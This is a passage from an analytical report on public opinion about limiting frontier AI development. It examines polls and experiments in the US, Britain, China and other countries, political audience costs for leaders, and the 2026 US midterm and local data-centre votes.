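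Fox News asked voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Balara reports an almost even split, 51% to 49%, with six in ten Democrats favoring coordination and six in ten Republicans favoring acting independently. The question did not mention any benefit of coordination, and "other countries" could mean Canada or China.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains a better test. In its June survey, respondents considered a proposal for shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, along with supporters' argument that the risks cross borders and opponents' argument that American development would slow while adversaries like China carried on without restrictions. Overall, 55% were in favour and 26% against. The standards would not involve mutual restraint with China, since supporters argued for coordinating with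 allies and opponents argued that China would stay outside.

In the same survey, the institute asked about a formal domestic safety review of advanced models. Opponents of the review warned of red tape, slower innovation and too much government control, but didn't mention China.

| Margin of support over opposition, points | Safety review at home | Shared standards while China continues |
|---|---|---|
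| Democrats | 40 | 27 |
| Republicans | 48 | 16 |
| Independents | 49 | 44 |

Republicans supported a domestic review about as strongly as independents did, but their margin was 32 points smaller for the international standards. The warning that China would continue may explain the difference, but the question about standards also warned that foreign governments would gain influence over American companies. Republicans who dislike international organisations therefore had a reason to object even if they never thought about the race with China. A pollster would have to remove one of the warnings to separate their effects.

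Support for a treaty can be high in both parties even after people hear that it could help enemies. The University of Maryland asked Americans about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Before giving their final view, respondents considered arguments on both sides, including that giving up such weapons could give an advantage to enemies who used them. 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the development of these weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%) hardly differed, though overall support had fallen from 81% in 2024.

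Public support for a ban would be harder to win for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons, because a ban on more powerful general-purpose systems would also block uses that many people want, including in medicine and business. Banning autonomous weapons takes nothing away from consumers, and the dangers of a machine built to kill are easy to imagine. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Republicans will reject any agreement once they hear that an enemy might benefit.

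### Trust that China would comply

A mutual agreement can become one-sided if China cheats. In the 2024 survey by the America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI development. The share was 82% among Republicans and 66% among Democrats.

Distrust on that scale looks fatal to any agreement, but it need not be. Suppose a voter compares an agreement with an unrestricted race, and counts the race as zero. Let a be the benefit the voter sees if both countries comply, b the harm if China cheats, and q the chance that China complies. The voter should support the agreement if

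q × a > (1 − q) × b, which is the same as q > b/(a + b).

A voter who thinks that being cheated would do twice as much harm as mutual compliance would do good must be at least two-thirds sure that China will comply before supporting an agreement. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to cut the harm to half the benefit of mutual compliance, the same voter would need to be only one-third sure, and could support the agreement while thinking China will probably break it. This may be why a treaty with an enforcement agency can attract three-quarters of the public when about as many say they don't trust China to keep an agreement. The two figures come from different surveys about different technologies, so this is only a possible explanation.

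Zhang and Dafoe also asked Americans how likely the United States and China were to be able to cooperate on various problems. The average answers ranged from 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties to 48% for making sure that AI systems act in line with human values. Americans therefore thought cooperation was difficult but far from hopeless. However, agreeing to cooperate is easier than complying for years, and the survey is too old to show what Americans think now.

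If the United States stops alone and China openly continues, q is zero and inspections are irrelevant. A voter would then support the halt only if they thought it made Americans safer on its own, for example because an American system is the one most likely to get out of control, or if they didn't want the United States to build such a system whatever China does. Many people may hold one of these views, but the polls discussed here don't measure how many.

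### A halt, an agreement and a smaller lead

The closest evidence on one-sided restraint comes from questions about limits and rules. In 2024, half the public still wanted limits after considering Chinese dominance, and in April 2026 a majority of voters chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A complete halt would get much less support. Only 21% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred a temporary ban to mandatory standards, and telling people that China would continue developing AI seems unlikely to win over many of the rest.

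Majorities still appear to support regulation when told that it means losing the lead to China, though by smaller margins. There is no good reason to expect a majority for a unilateral halt when voters could have standards instead. It is less clear what voters would choose if the only alternative to a halt were no regulation. The ban led that option by 46 points in June 2026, which is more than the 30-point fall in the lead for limits that the America's New Majority Project recorded. That comparison spans two years and two different questions, so it is weak evidence that a halt could keep its lead.

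Voters also seem to support the elements of a slowdown that keeps America ahead of China. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% thought it more important to keep powerful AI from America's enemies and maintain the country's strategic advantage, while 17% thought it more important to give developers the freedom to innovate. Democrats (77%) and Republicans (74%) largely agreed on the first option. That option combines two goals, but the result suggests that people who want an advantage over China don't necessarily want American companies to move as fast as they can.

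A country can also protect its lead by slowing its rival. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 64% of respondents and 72% of Republicans supported restricting exports of AI software and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. Respondents had first heard that the restrictions could hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own industries. Swartz also reports that in March 2025 a majority of voters wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's AI development. A president could therefore limit AI at home, tighten export controls, and tell voters that the United States would keep its lead.

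That combination might make a mutual agreement harder to get, because China would have less reason to accept limits from a government that was also trying to hold it back. The president would have to choose between pressuring China to protect the lead, which Republicans in particular support, and offering it something in return for compliance. If he chose an agreement, approval could also depend on how China behaved afterwards, as it did in the Arctic experiment. A credible report of Chinese cheating would quickly make the American limit look one-sided and give the president a good excuse to resume development.

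## Public opinion in Britain, China and other countries

An international limit on frontier AI would bind other governments as well as the American one. China would have to stop trying to overtake the United States, and countries such as Britain, France and India might have to give up hope of building such systems themselves. Their leaders have also made promises about AI, and they answer to different voters or, in China's case, to none.

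Polls find strong support for AI rules in most countries surveyed. There is much less evidence on whether people would accept limits on their own country's AI ambitions, and hardly any on how they would judge a leader who agreed to them.

### An experiment in seven countries

The best comparison between countries comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. They used a conjoint experiment. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short introduction to the benefits and risks. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

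- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

People picked the proposal they preferred from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

People chose proposals that favoured safety about 56% of the time and proposals that favoured innovation about 44%, a 12-point gap. Governments also had an advantage over firms, and international rules over national ones, but these advantages were only about a quarter as large.

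When people had to choose between safety and innovation, they sided with safety more often than the 12 points suggest. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so it couldn't affect the choice. To produce the overall result, people must have chosen safety in about 61% of the other pairs. That is a clear lead, but far below the 85% or more support that some polls find for safety rules. People chose the innovation proposal in nearly 40% of the direct comparisons, sometimes no doubt because they liked its other features.

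| Country | Support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Preference for safety over innovation | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically significant | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | International |
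| Brazil | 5.28 | Moderate | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Moderate | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Weak | No clear preference | International |

The last column shows that respondents in five countries preferred international rules, but those in China and the United States did not. This is discouraging for supporters of a treaty, because these two countries' agreement would matter most. Lundgren and Tallberg think the difference reflects the two countries' competitive positions. People in a leading country may feel they have more to lose from shared rules, and people in the others may see international rules as their only way to influence systems built elsewhere.

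The weak preferences for safety in China and India may have different causes. The Indian survey reached few people with little education, so some respondents were given more than 17 times the average weight to compensate. Such unequal weights make an estimate much less precise. By a standard formula, India's 2,060 respondents provide about as much information as 300 equally weighted ones, while China's 2,036 provide about as much as 1,900. The Indian result could therefore be weak partly by chance. In the main text, Lundgren and Tallberg treat it as a modest but real preference, though their supplement lists it with China's among those that just miss statistical significance.

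China's result also just missed significance (p = 0.072). Without weights, the Chinese and Indian preferences both become significant, which makes it more likely that they exist. The Chinese preference is probably small, though, because the estimate is fairly precise. A rough calculation from the sample size and the p-value puts safety's advantage in China at one or two points, compared with 12 across all seven countries.

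People with a university education, a high income and a managerial or professional job put less weight on safety and more on government authority than everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, the people around a leader may be less cautious about AI than voters are, because most officials and advisers come from this group. But well-paid managers in an online survey may differ from generals or party donors, so the result can't show what an elite audience would demand.

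Left-right ideology made no difference to what people wanted from regulation, but those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally leaned more towards safety. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), however, conclude that political orientation does shape how Britons see AI. They also measured whether people were libertarian or authoritarian, which a left-right scale misses, and they studied perceptions of AI as well as its regulation.

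The experiment tests what people want regulation to achieve, not how they react when a government abandons an ambition. Respondents weren't told that their country had promised to lead in AI or that a leader had changed course. None of the proposals included a cap or pause, so a respondent could choose safety every time and still expect AI to advance at its present speed. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that governments that put innovation first may face more public resistance, but this is a prediction, because they didn't ask about votes or approval. At most, the results suggest that P, the gain from restraint without a pledge, could be positive in Britain, Germany and the United States if voters saw the restraint as a safety measure, and may be close to zero in China.

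### What Britons want

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a survey of 2,911 British adults from December 2025, using data collected by YouGov. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 adults in April. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* summarises a YouGov poll of 2,344 adults from early 2025. The oldest of these polls is in *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) from ITIF, a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry.

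| Question | Cautious answer, % | Opposite answer, % |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger laws or voluntary guidelines (Stone) | 85 | 10 |
| Government power to halt risky systems, or trust in companies (Stone) | 78 | 10 |
| Close regulation even if it slows development (King's College London) | 66 | Not given |
| AI is developing too fast or too slowly (Stone) | 65 | 2 |
| A ban on AI smarter than humans (Slashdot) | 60 | Not given |
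| Move responsibly at the expense of speed, or fast to stay at the frontier (ITIF) | 43 | 39 |

Britons and Americans give similar answers to general questions about AI, and similar shares of both think it is developing too fast. The 60% support for banning AI smarter than humans may be partly due to the lack of an alternative, since American support for a ban fell sharply when people could choose mandatory standards instead. *2025 Poll Results* (2025), from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, reports 73% support for "halting the quick development" of superintelligence, but someone could agree with that and still accept slow development.

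ITIF's question is the only one in the table that mentions the country's position, and the only one with a close result. American pollsters found the same pattern when they brought up China. But the date of ITIF's poll may explain part of the difference, because opinion has moved since. Stone cites a series of surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Support for regulation in that series rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024/25. In another Ada Lovelace Institute survey, reported in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, 89% wanted an independent regulator with enforcement powers. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September 2026, suggests that opinion has become more negative still. Nobody seems to have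 repeated ITIF's question, so it isn't clear whether Britons would still split evenly.

Elena Simperl, who directs the AI institute at King's College London, interprets her university's survey as showing that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better. That is hard to accept as a description of the whole public, since 65% told Stone's pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Simperl may still be right about what many people would settle for. Two-thirds would accept slower development in exchange for close regulation, which is a weaker position than wanting AI to slow down for its own sake.

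Compare the Cloud's *half of Britons say government is not moving fast enough on AI* cites a poll for ICS.AI, a company that sells AI to public bodies, as evidence that people want the opposite of a slowdown. The headline result doesn't establish that, because a person who wants a safety law passed this year could also say the government isn't moving fast enough.

### Britain's two promises

British governments have promised both to regulate AI and to lead in it. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, notes that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That year's King's Speech, which set out the government's legislative plans, repeated the promise. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, also wanted to make Britain an AI "superpower". His government's AI Opportunities Action Plan described the existing approach,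 which relied on no new AI law, as a source of strength.

The two promises didn't have to conflict, but the government acted on the second and delayed the first. No AI bill has appeared. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government now wants common international safeguards before it legislates at home. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, who said on 6 December that he understood the public's demand for action but thought a law that cut off Britain's access to frontier models would be counterproductive, since companies in the United States and China build them first.

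Britain offers something close to a test of the ordinary audience cost, except that Labour promised caution rather than threatening action, and then did not pass an AI safety law. In the American experiments on military threats, people punished leaders less for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict than for backing down from a threat to intervene. If voters treat AI the same way, they should punish Labour fairly lightly for the missing law.

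At first sight, Stone's survey suggests that Labour could lose many votes over AI. Only about 44% of people who voted Labour in 2024 would do so again, leaving the party with a committed base of 14% of the electorate. Those leaving were markedly more worried about AI than those staying. They saw more risks, felt less protected and were more likely to say AI was moving too fast. Stone also finds that people who favour regulation are more politically active, and concludes that they will punish a government that doesn't deliver it.

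The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. People who distrust the government are likely to abandon the governing party and to doubt that anyone will control AI, even if AI has no influence on their vote. Stone's own account of where the defectors go fits this explanation. Worry about AI is similar across the country, while trust in government separates the places moving to Reform UK, on the populist right, from those moving to the Greens. Stone acknowledges that AI is not the only reason for Labour's losses, but the survey can't show that AI contributed to them.

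The timing is a problem too. Stone notes that voters had formed a poor view of Labour's competence within its first six months, before many of them could have thought of the AI bill as late. Few people probably knew about the bill anyway. When the survey asked about the AI Security Institute, the government team that tests frontier models and was due to get legal powers, 54% had no opinion of it, and voters who had never heard of the institute are unlikely to have noticed that it didn't get those powers.

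There is no good evidence that Labour has lost support because of the delay. To test this, a pollster could compare voters who were equally unhappy with the government in 2024 but differed in how much they worried about AI, and see which group was more likely to abandon Labour. A simpler method would be to tell half the respondents in a survey about the broken promise and then ask everyone how they would vote.

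The government has nevertheless become more cautious in what it says. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes ministers struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government also proposed a clause for its cyber security bill that month that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. In November a House of Commons committee with a Labour majority listed the lack of a power to stop dangerous AI among the gaps in British law (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

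On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, warned that self-improving AI could bring the world to a dangerous tipping point. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. This is another public promise, this time about caution, and because it names a date and a document, a failure would be easier to see than the absence of a bill. Public opinion may have encouraged the change, but Burnham had also just heard warnings from the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and the polls can't separate their influence from the public's.

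Britain could also keep its promise to be a superpower without building frontier AI. Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* quotes Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster. He thinks Britain has little chance of competing with the United States and China in developing AI, and that its best hope is to lead in using it. A prime minister who accepted a limit on training frontier models could make a similar argument and claim to have kept the promise. Voters may not care much about the promise, whether it means building AI or using it. In the institute's own poll of more than 3,700 adults, 38% saw AI mainly as an economic risk and 20% as an opportunity.

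### Would other countries give up their own AI?

People who care little about beating China may still want their country to have AI of its own. Stone tested this by asking three randomly chosen groups of Britons how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI capabilities. The first group read only that question, the second read it with "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and the third read it with "before China does" added.

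With the neutral wording, 53% said it was extremely or very important. Mentioning the United States raised this by 10 points. Mentioning China raised it by only 2, though answers became more extreme. The share who said "extremely important" rose from 25% to 32%, and the share who gave the lowest rating rose from 7% to 10%. Each group had roughly 900 people, so chance could plausibly explain differences of less than about five points, which includes the 2-point rise for China but not the 10-point rise for the United States.

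Stone also argues that Green voters respond to the American wording and Reform voters to the Chinese one, and that naming the wrong rival can backfire. The evidence is much weaker for the Greens. They made up about 6% of the sample by their 2024 vote, or about 55 people in each group, so even the 20-point effect of mentioning the United States is barely distinguishable from chance. The 8-point drop when the question mentioned China could easily be due to chance.

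If the main result is right, a British leader who agreed to a limit would have to worry more about looking dependent on the United States than about losing to China. When people had to choose between two statements, the view that relying on American companies leaves Britain too dependent on foreign powers led by 54 points. A mutual limit that also bound American companies would be easier to defend against that complaint than one that stopped only British developers. Reynolds, however, thinks Britain needs American models too much to risk a law that might drive them away. The British polls discussed here did not measure whether people would still want the law if it carried that risk.

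People can also want their country to have its own AI capabilities without wanting it to develop the most powerful systems. A country could, for example, build data centres and train smaller models for its hospitals and courts. Stone's question didn't distinguish between support for this kind of national capability and support for building the most powerful systems.

In June 2026, Politico reported a wider poll, in which the British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Respondents in 11 of the countries saw China as the leader in AI (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. In Germany, only 23% thought the United States was dominant.

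Accounts of the poll differ on how common that view is. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a clear majority in each of the 11 countries. But the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports at least 40% for Canada, Britain and France, which might make it the most common answer there but not a majority.

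The question also seems very sensitive to wording. Just over half of the Americans in Public First's poll saw the United States as dominant, and 24% said China. In a Pew Research Center poll the same month, more Americans said China was ahead than said the United States was. Half of Pew's respondents called the two equal or weren't sure, which can explain why both countries scored low, but not why the order changed. Perhaps people associate "dominant" with companies and power, and "more advanced" with technology. Whatever the reason, these results are too unstable to support claims about how national pride would affect a vote.

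People in France or Canada may see little to lose in giving up a race their country was never going to win, or they may want their own systems all the more. American polls can't show which reaction is more common, and the other polls discussed here don't cover whether French, Indian or South Korean voters think their country should forgo frontier AI.

India looks like the hardest of these countries to persuade. Dahlkamp reports a widespread and persistent belief in India and Singapore that AI will benefit society. Lundgren and Tallberg found the lowest support for regulation in India and one of the weakest preferences for safety. Yet their Indian respondents preferred international rules to national ones. An Indian leader might therefore find it easier to join an international agreement than to defend a limit on its own merits, particularly if the agreement guaranteed access to the benefits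 of AI.

Trust in government would also matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate it, while Europeans and North Americans are more sceptical. In Stone's poll, only 18% of British respondents said they had any trust in the government's ability to control AI. A leader in Singapore who cited an alarming safety test would probably find more people ready to believe it than a leader in Britain would, but fewer who already wanted a reason to slow down.

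In Australia, as in the United States, poll results depend on the options offered. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), sponsored by a campaign for AI safety, found that 69% of respondents preferred strict rules when the only alternative was minimal ones. A balance between safety and innovation was the most popular answer when people could choose it.

Worry about AI doesn't always lead people to want restraint from their own side. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, France, Germany, Taiwan and Britain, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). They expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of its military uses, but these people were more supportive. The researchers suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity because it is dangerous. People who tend to agree with survey statements may also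 have agreed with both. If the first explanation is right, a leader who frightened the public about AI to justify a limit could increase demand for military systems.

AI may already be important enough to affect votes in some of these countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that more than one in three people in the Public First poll named AI development as one of their main worries for the next five years, and that AI ranked ahead of immigration and energy security. But a person can have many top concerns and vote on only one of them.

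### Who could punish a Chinese leader?

China's government has also pledged to lead in AI, announcing in 2017 that the country would become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Unlike "dominance", that goal has a date, though the government can decide what counts as success. Voters cannot remove China's leader for abandoning the goal, so any audience cost would have to come from somewhere other than elections.

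Jessica Weeks argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that an autocrat's threats can be about as credible as a democratic leader's. This requires that senior officials can act together against the autocrat, as Soviet officials did when they removed Khrushchev in 1964, and that foreign governments can see they have this power. A personal dictator's threats are less credible because he controls the careers and safety of everyone around him, so nobody can punish him for bluffing.

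Single-party regimes usually belong in the first group, but China has moved towards the second. Xi Jinping ended the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has filled the leadership with allies. This should make a retreat on AI less politically risky for him, because officials who might object are less able to act together. It also makes that risk harder for outsiders to judge. An American president can count likely votes in the Senate but knows little about what Politburo members say to each other.

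Even officials who can't remove Xi could obstruct a slowdown by being slow to carry out a cap on computing power, or by letting companies in their provinces evade it. These officials know a good deal about the technology and China's position, so a public justification written for ordinary citizens would do little to change their minds. Goldfien's argument about informed elites in autocracies leads to the same conclusion, and also suggests that a Chinese leader wouldn't need a reputation as a hawk to persuade such officials.

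Citizens can also matter through protest. In a 2013 article, Jessica Chen Weiss compared two crises between China and the United States. The Chinese government allowed large anti-American demonstrations after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. Weiss argues that allowing protest is risky because a crowd that gathers to denounce foreigners can turn on a government that seems weak. Taking that risk shows that the government would find it hard to back down, while preventing protest shows that it wants room to compromise.

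An AI limit alone seems unlikely to cause street protests, since it involves no dead citizens or lost territory. American pressure could change that. If Washington offered to lift its restrictions on advanced chip sales in return for a Chinese cap, nationalists could call the deal surrender to blackmail. Weiss's argument suggests that foreign governments should watch how the Chinese authorities treat angry online commentary about the deal during the talks. If the authorities let it spread, they may be preparing to refuse the deal, and if they delete it, they are probably keeping open the option of signing.

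In survey experiments, Weiss and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that the Chinese public disapproved more of inaction after the government had explicitly threatened force. But people also approved of vague threats that the government never carried out, and they supported restraint more when the government justified it by pointing to future success. If this carries over to AI, a leader could accept a cap while still promising technological greatness, and describe the cap as a pause on the way to victory.

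*Can China Back Down?* (2018), by Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston, examined whether a Chinese leader could make a retreat more acceptable, using a survey about a confrontation with Japan over islands both countries claim. Several justifications reduced disapproval of backing down, including appeals to China's identity as a peaceful nation, warnings that war would harm economic development, and mediation by the United Nations. These resemble the reasons that helped presidents in American experiments, although none requires new information.

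A Chinese leader could similarly present a limit on AI as proof that China is a responsible power, as protection for jobs and social stability, or as part of an agreement reached through the United Nations. The economic argument would be harder to make for limiting AI than for avoiding war. Avoiding a war protects growth, whereas capping AI might reduce it, and many people in China may be counting on AI to make them richer.

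A Chinese leader also has an advantage over democratic leaders because the government controls the news. Audience costs depend on people hearing about the retreat, and the government could slow its laboratories without telling anyone. But a secret limit would be of little use in an agreement, because Americans who doubt that China will comply would want to see evidence of it. A more visible limit would expose the leader to more criticism at home.

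### What do Chinese people think about AI?

In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, Chinese respondents showed the highest support for regulation of any of the seven countries but the smallest clear preference for safety. These results are consistent if respondents see regulation as a way for the state to guide AI rather than hold it back. They preferred governments to firms as rule-makers by a wider margin than respondents in any other country studied, and they preferred national rules to international ones. These views resemble official Chinese policy, which combines rapid development with state control.

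That resemblance could mean that the public agrees with the government, that people repeat what they have read in the state media, or that they give the answer that seems safest. Self-censorship in Chinese surveys can be substantial. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg measured it in 2019 with list experiments, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so that nobody can tell which ones. One group's list included an extra statement supporting the regime, and they estimated how many people agreed with it by comparing that group's answers with those of a group that saw the list without it. Estimated support was about 25 percentage points lower than when people answered directly.

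Questions about AI are less dangerous to answer than questions about the Communist Party, so the bias should be smaller. It probably affects some questions more than others. Agreeing that AI needs regulation, for example, is safe in a country whose government already regulates it. The answers from China also varied much less than those from elsewhere, which would be expected if many respondents picked a moderately positive answer without thinking hard. Because Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than other respondents did, Lundgren and Tallberg rely more on the choices between pairs of proposals. Those choices also give some protection against self-censorship, because picking one proposal from a pair doesn't reveal which feature decided the choice.

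A more serious problem may be that 46% of the Chinese respondents had a high level of education, while only about 15% of China's population had been to college, according to the 2020 census. Weighting hardly changed the survey figure, which must have stayed above a third because no respondent counted for less than three-quarters of an average one. The survey's category may be broader than college, and the census figure includes children, but the sample still looks much more educated than the country.

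The Chinese sample's tilt towards urban professionals might make China appear keener on innovation than it is. High-status respondents across the seven countries put less weight on safety, and if the same is true within China, a sample with more farmers and factory workers would lean further towards safety. But the government can least ignore discontent among urban professionals, so their views may be a better guide to the political risk of limiting AI than the national average.

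Other sources add little about Chinese opinion. Public First didn't poll in China. Jungherr and colleagues did, and found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI there, as in the other eight countries. Chinese respondents evidently distinguish between uses of AI. But the question concerned weapons, so the result isn't evidence of support for a cap on commercial systems.

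None of these surveys asked Chinese citizens how they would judge a government that accepted a limit. An experiment could describe the same limit to everyone and vary only whether Beijing had proposed it or had agreed to it under American pressure. If approval differed greatly between the two versions, how the United States asked for a limit could matter more to a Chinese leader than its terms.

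## The 2026 US elections as a test

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected a new Congress. The president had promised to win the AI race and was still trying to, and his party lost heavily. On the same day, voters in dozens of towns and counties turned against data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems. Together, these results look like a reverse audience cost, in which voters punish a leader for keeping his pledge.

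But the election could show only one of the four approval figures, the one for a president who makes the pledge and continues. It could not show how Trump's party would have done if he had slowed AI down. The results are more useful for the narrower question of whether people who tell pollsters they are worried about AI act on that worry when they vote.

### How much AI mattered to voters

Two polls taken after people had voted seem to contradict each other. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC News' exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A week later, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

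Three other polls help explain the gap. The Associated Press asked voters about the same issue in its election survey, the AP Voter Poll. Before the election, NBC and the firm TrueDot each asked people to name the single most important issue.

| Poll | Question, in substance | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor were AI and data centres in your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% major |
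| AP Voter Poll | How big a factor were AI data centres in your vote? | About 25% crucial |
| NBC, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centres |
| TrueDot, October | What is the most important issue in your vote? | 3% data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1% AI |

NBC's exit poll let voters rate more than one issue as important. Corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90% of voters, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74%, immigration enforcement for 73%, and AI and data centres for 56%. These figures total 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major. Someone who cared most about prices, then corruption, then the war could easily be among the 56% and still not choose AI in a poll that allowed only one answer.

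The result also depends on how the options were worded. Mills quotes Buchanan's summary of the Cygnal result, not the question itself, so it isn't clear whether data centres counted as "AI" or had their own option. A voter angry that a data centre might raise their electricity bill could also have chosen the cost of living. Christian Britschgi makes this argument in the libertarian magazine Reason and calls 2026 a data centre election after all. He adds that 3% is a lot for an issue that nobody would have named in 2024.

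About a quarter of voters called data centres crucial in both the NBC exit poll and the AP one, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)). In the AP poll, roughly half called the cost of living and government corruption crucial (EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026)). By that measure, data centres mattered about half as much as the biggest issues, which is still far more than the 1% figure suggests.

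TrueDot also tested how much the answer depends on how the question is asked. Shortly before the election, it surveyed 1,952 registered voters and split them randomly into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only people who said yes were asked how much. In that half, only 33% said data centres had influenced their vote. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote if the question assumes it did. OpenAI paid for the poll and had an obvious interest in a low number, but that can't explain a 24-point gap between two random halves of the same sample.

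Even the 33% probably overestimates how many votes changed, because someone who was always going to vote Democratic can truthfully say that a candidate's opposition to data centres was one more reason to do so. TrueDot, too, asked about data centres, and none of these polls asked whether a candidate's position on frontier AI would change a vote.

Voters can favour a policy by a large majority and still give it very little weight in an election. The progressive polling project Navigator asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose between a progressive and a conservative position on a series of issues. *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports that they favoured more regulation against AI's risks by 48 points, but the progressive position on lowering costs by only 16. Yet when the same survey asked which five issues mattered most to their vote, 60% included inflation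 and the cost of living, according to *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026). Similarly, Cygnal's respondents hardly ever said AI had driven their vote, but when asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

A small group of single-issue voters can still decide a close race, but data centres probably didn't decide Ohio's Senate race. The Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". If turnout was unaffected, at least 2.5% of voters would have had to switch from Husted to Brown because of data centres to change the result. That is nearly as many as the 3% who named data centres as their top issue nationally, and most of those 3% presumably didn't switch parties. The share may have been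 higher in Ohio, which had more local fights over data centres than any other state, but Brown's campaign would still have had to be unusually persuasive to win the seat on this issue.

### The local votes on data centres

Direct votes on data centres gave a much clearer result, a landslide against development, though counts differ slightly. Mills counts 41 local contests on 3 November, of which the side against development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported or helped construction. Lundry, who ran a tracker of the results, counts 47 measures in ten states, with the restrictive side winning 46. Reason reports two losses for that side.

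Across Lundry's 47 measures, about 73% of some 260,000 votes went to the restrictive side. The city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned 546 acres for data centres in February, and residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. About 80% voted to overturn them, even though the deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

The margin depended on what people were voting on.

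| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side, % |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81 |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79 |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78 |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74 |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71 |
| Rules on how towns approve large projects | 5 | 51 |

The measures in the last row did not mention data centres. One of them, in Harwood, North Dakota, was the only measure in Lundry's count to fail. About three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a requirement for independent review and a public hearing before the town could approve a large industrial project. They may just have disliked the extra procedure, so the result was not clearly a vote for data centres.

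These elections are better evidence than a poll in one respect, because a town that voted for a ban got it. But the 47 places aren't a representative sample of the country, because measures mostly reach the ballot where somebody wants to contest the issue, as in Wilmington. The places are also small, with about 5,500 votes on the average measure, and all the measures together drew well under 1% of the votes cast nationally that day.

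Opposition crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the Newsweek webinar that Democratic and Republican areas voted almost the same way on these restrictions. A CBS News exit poll, which Lundry cites, found that 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community.

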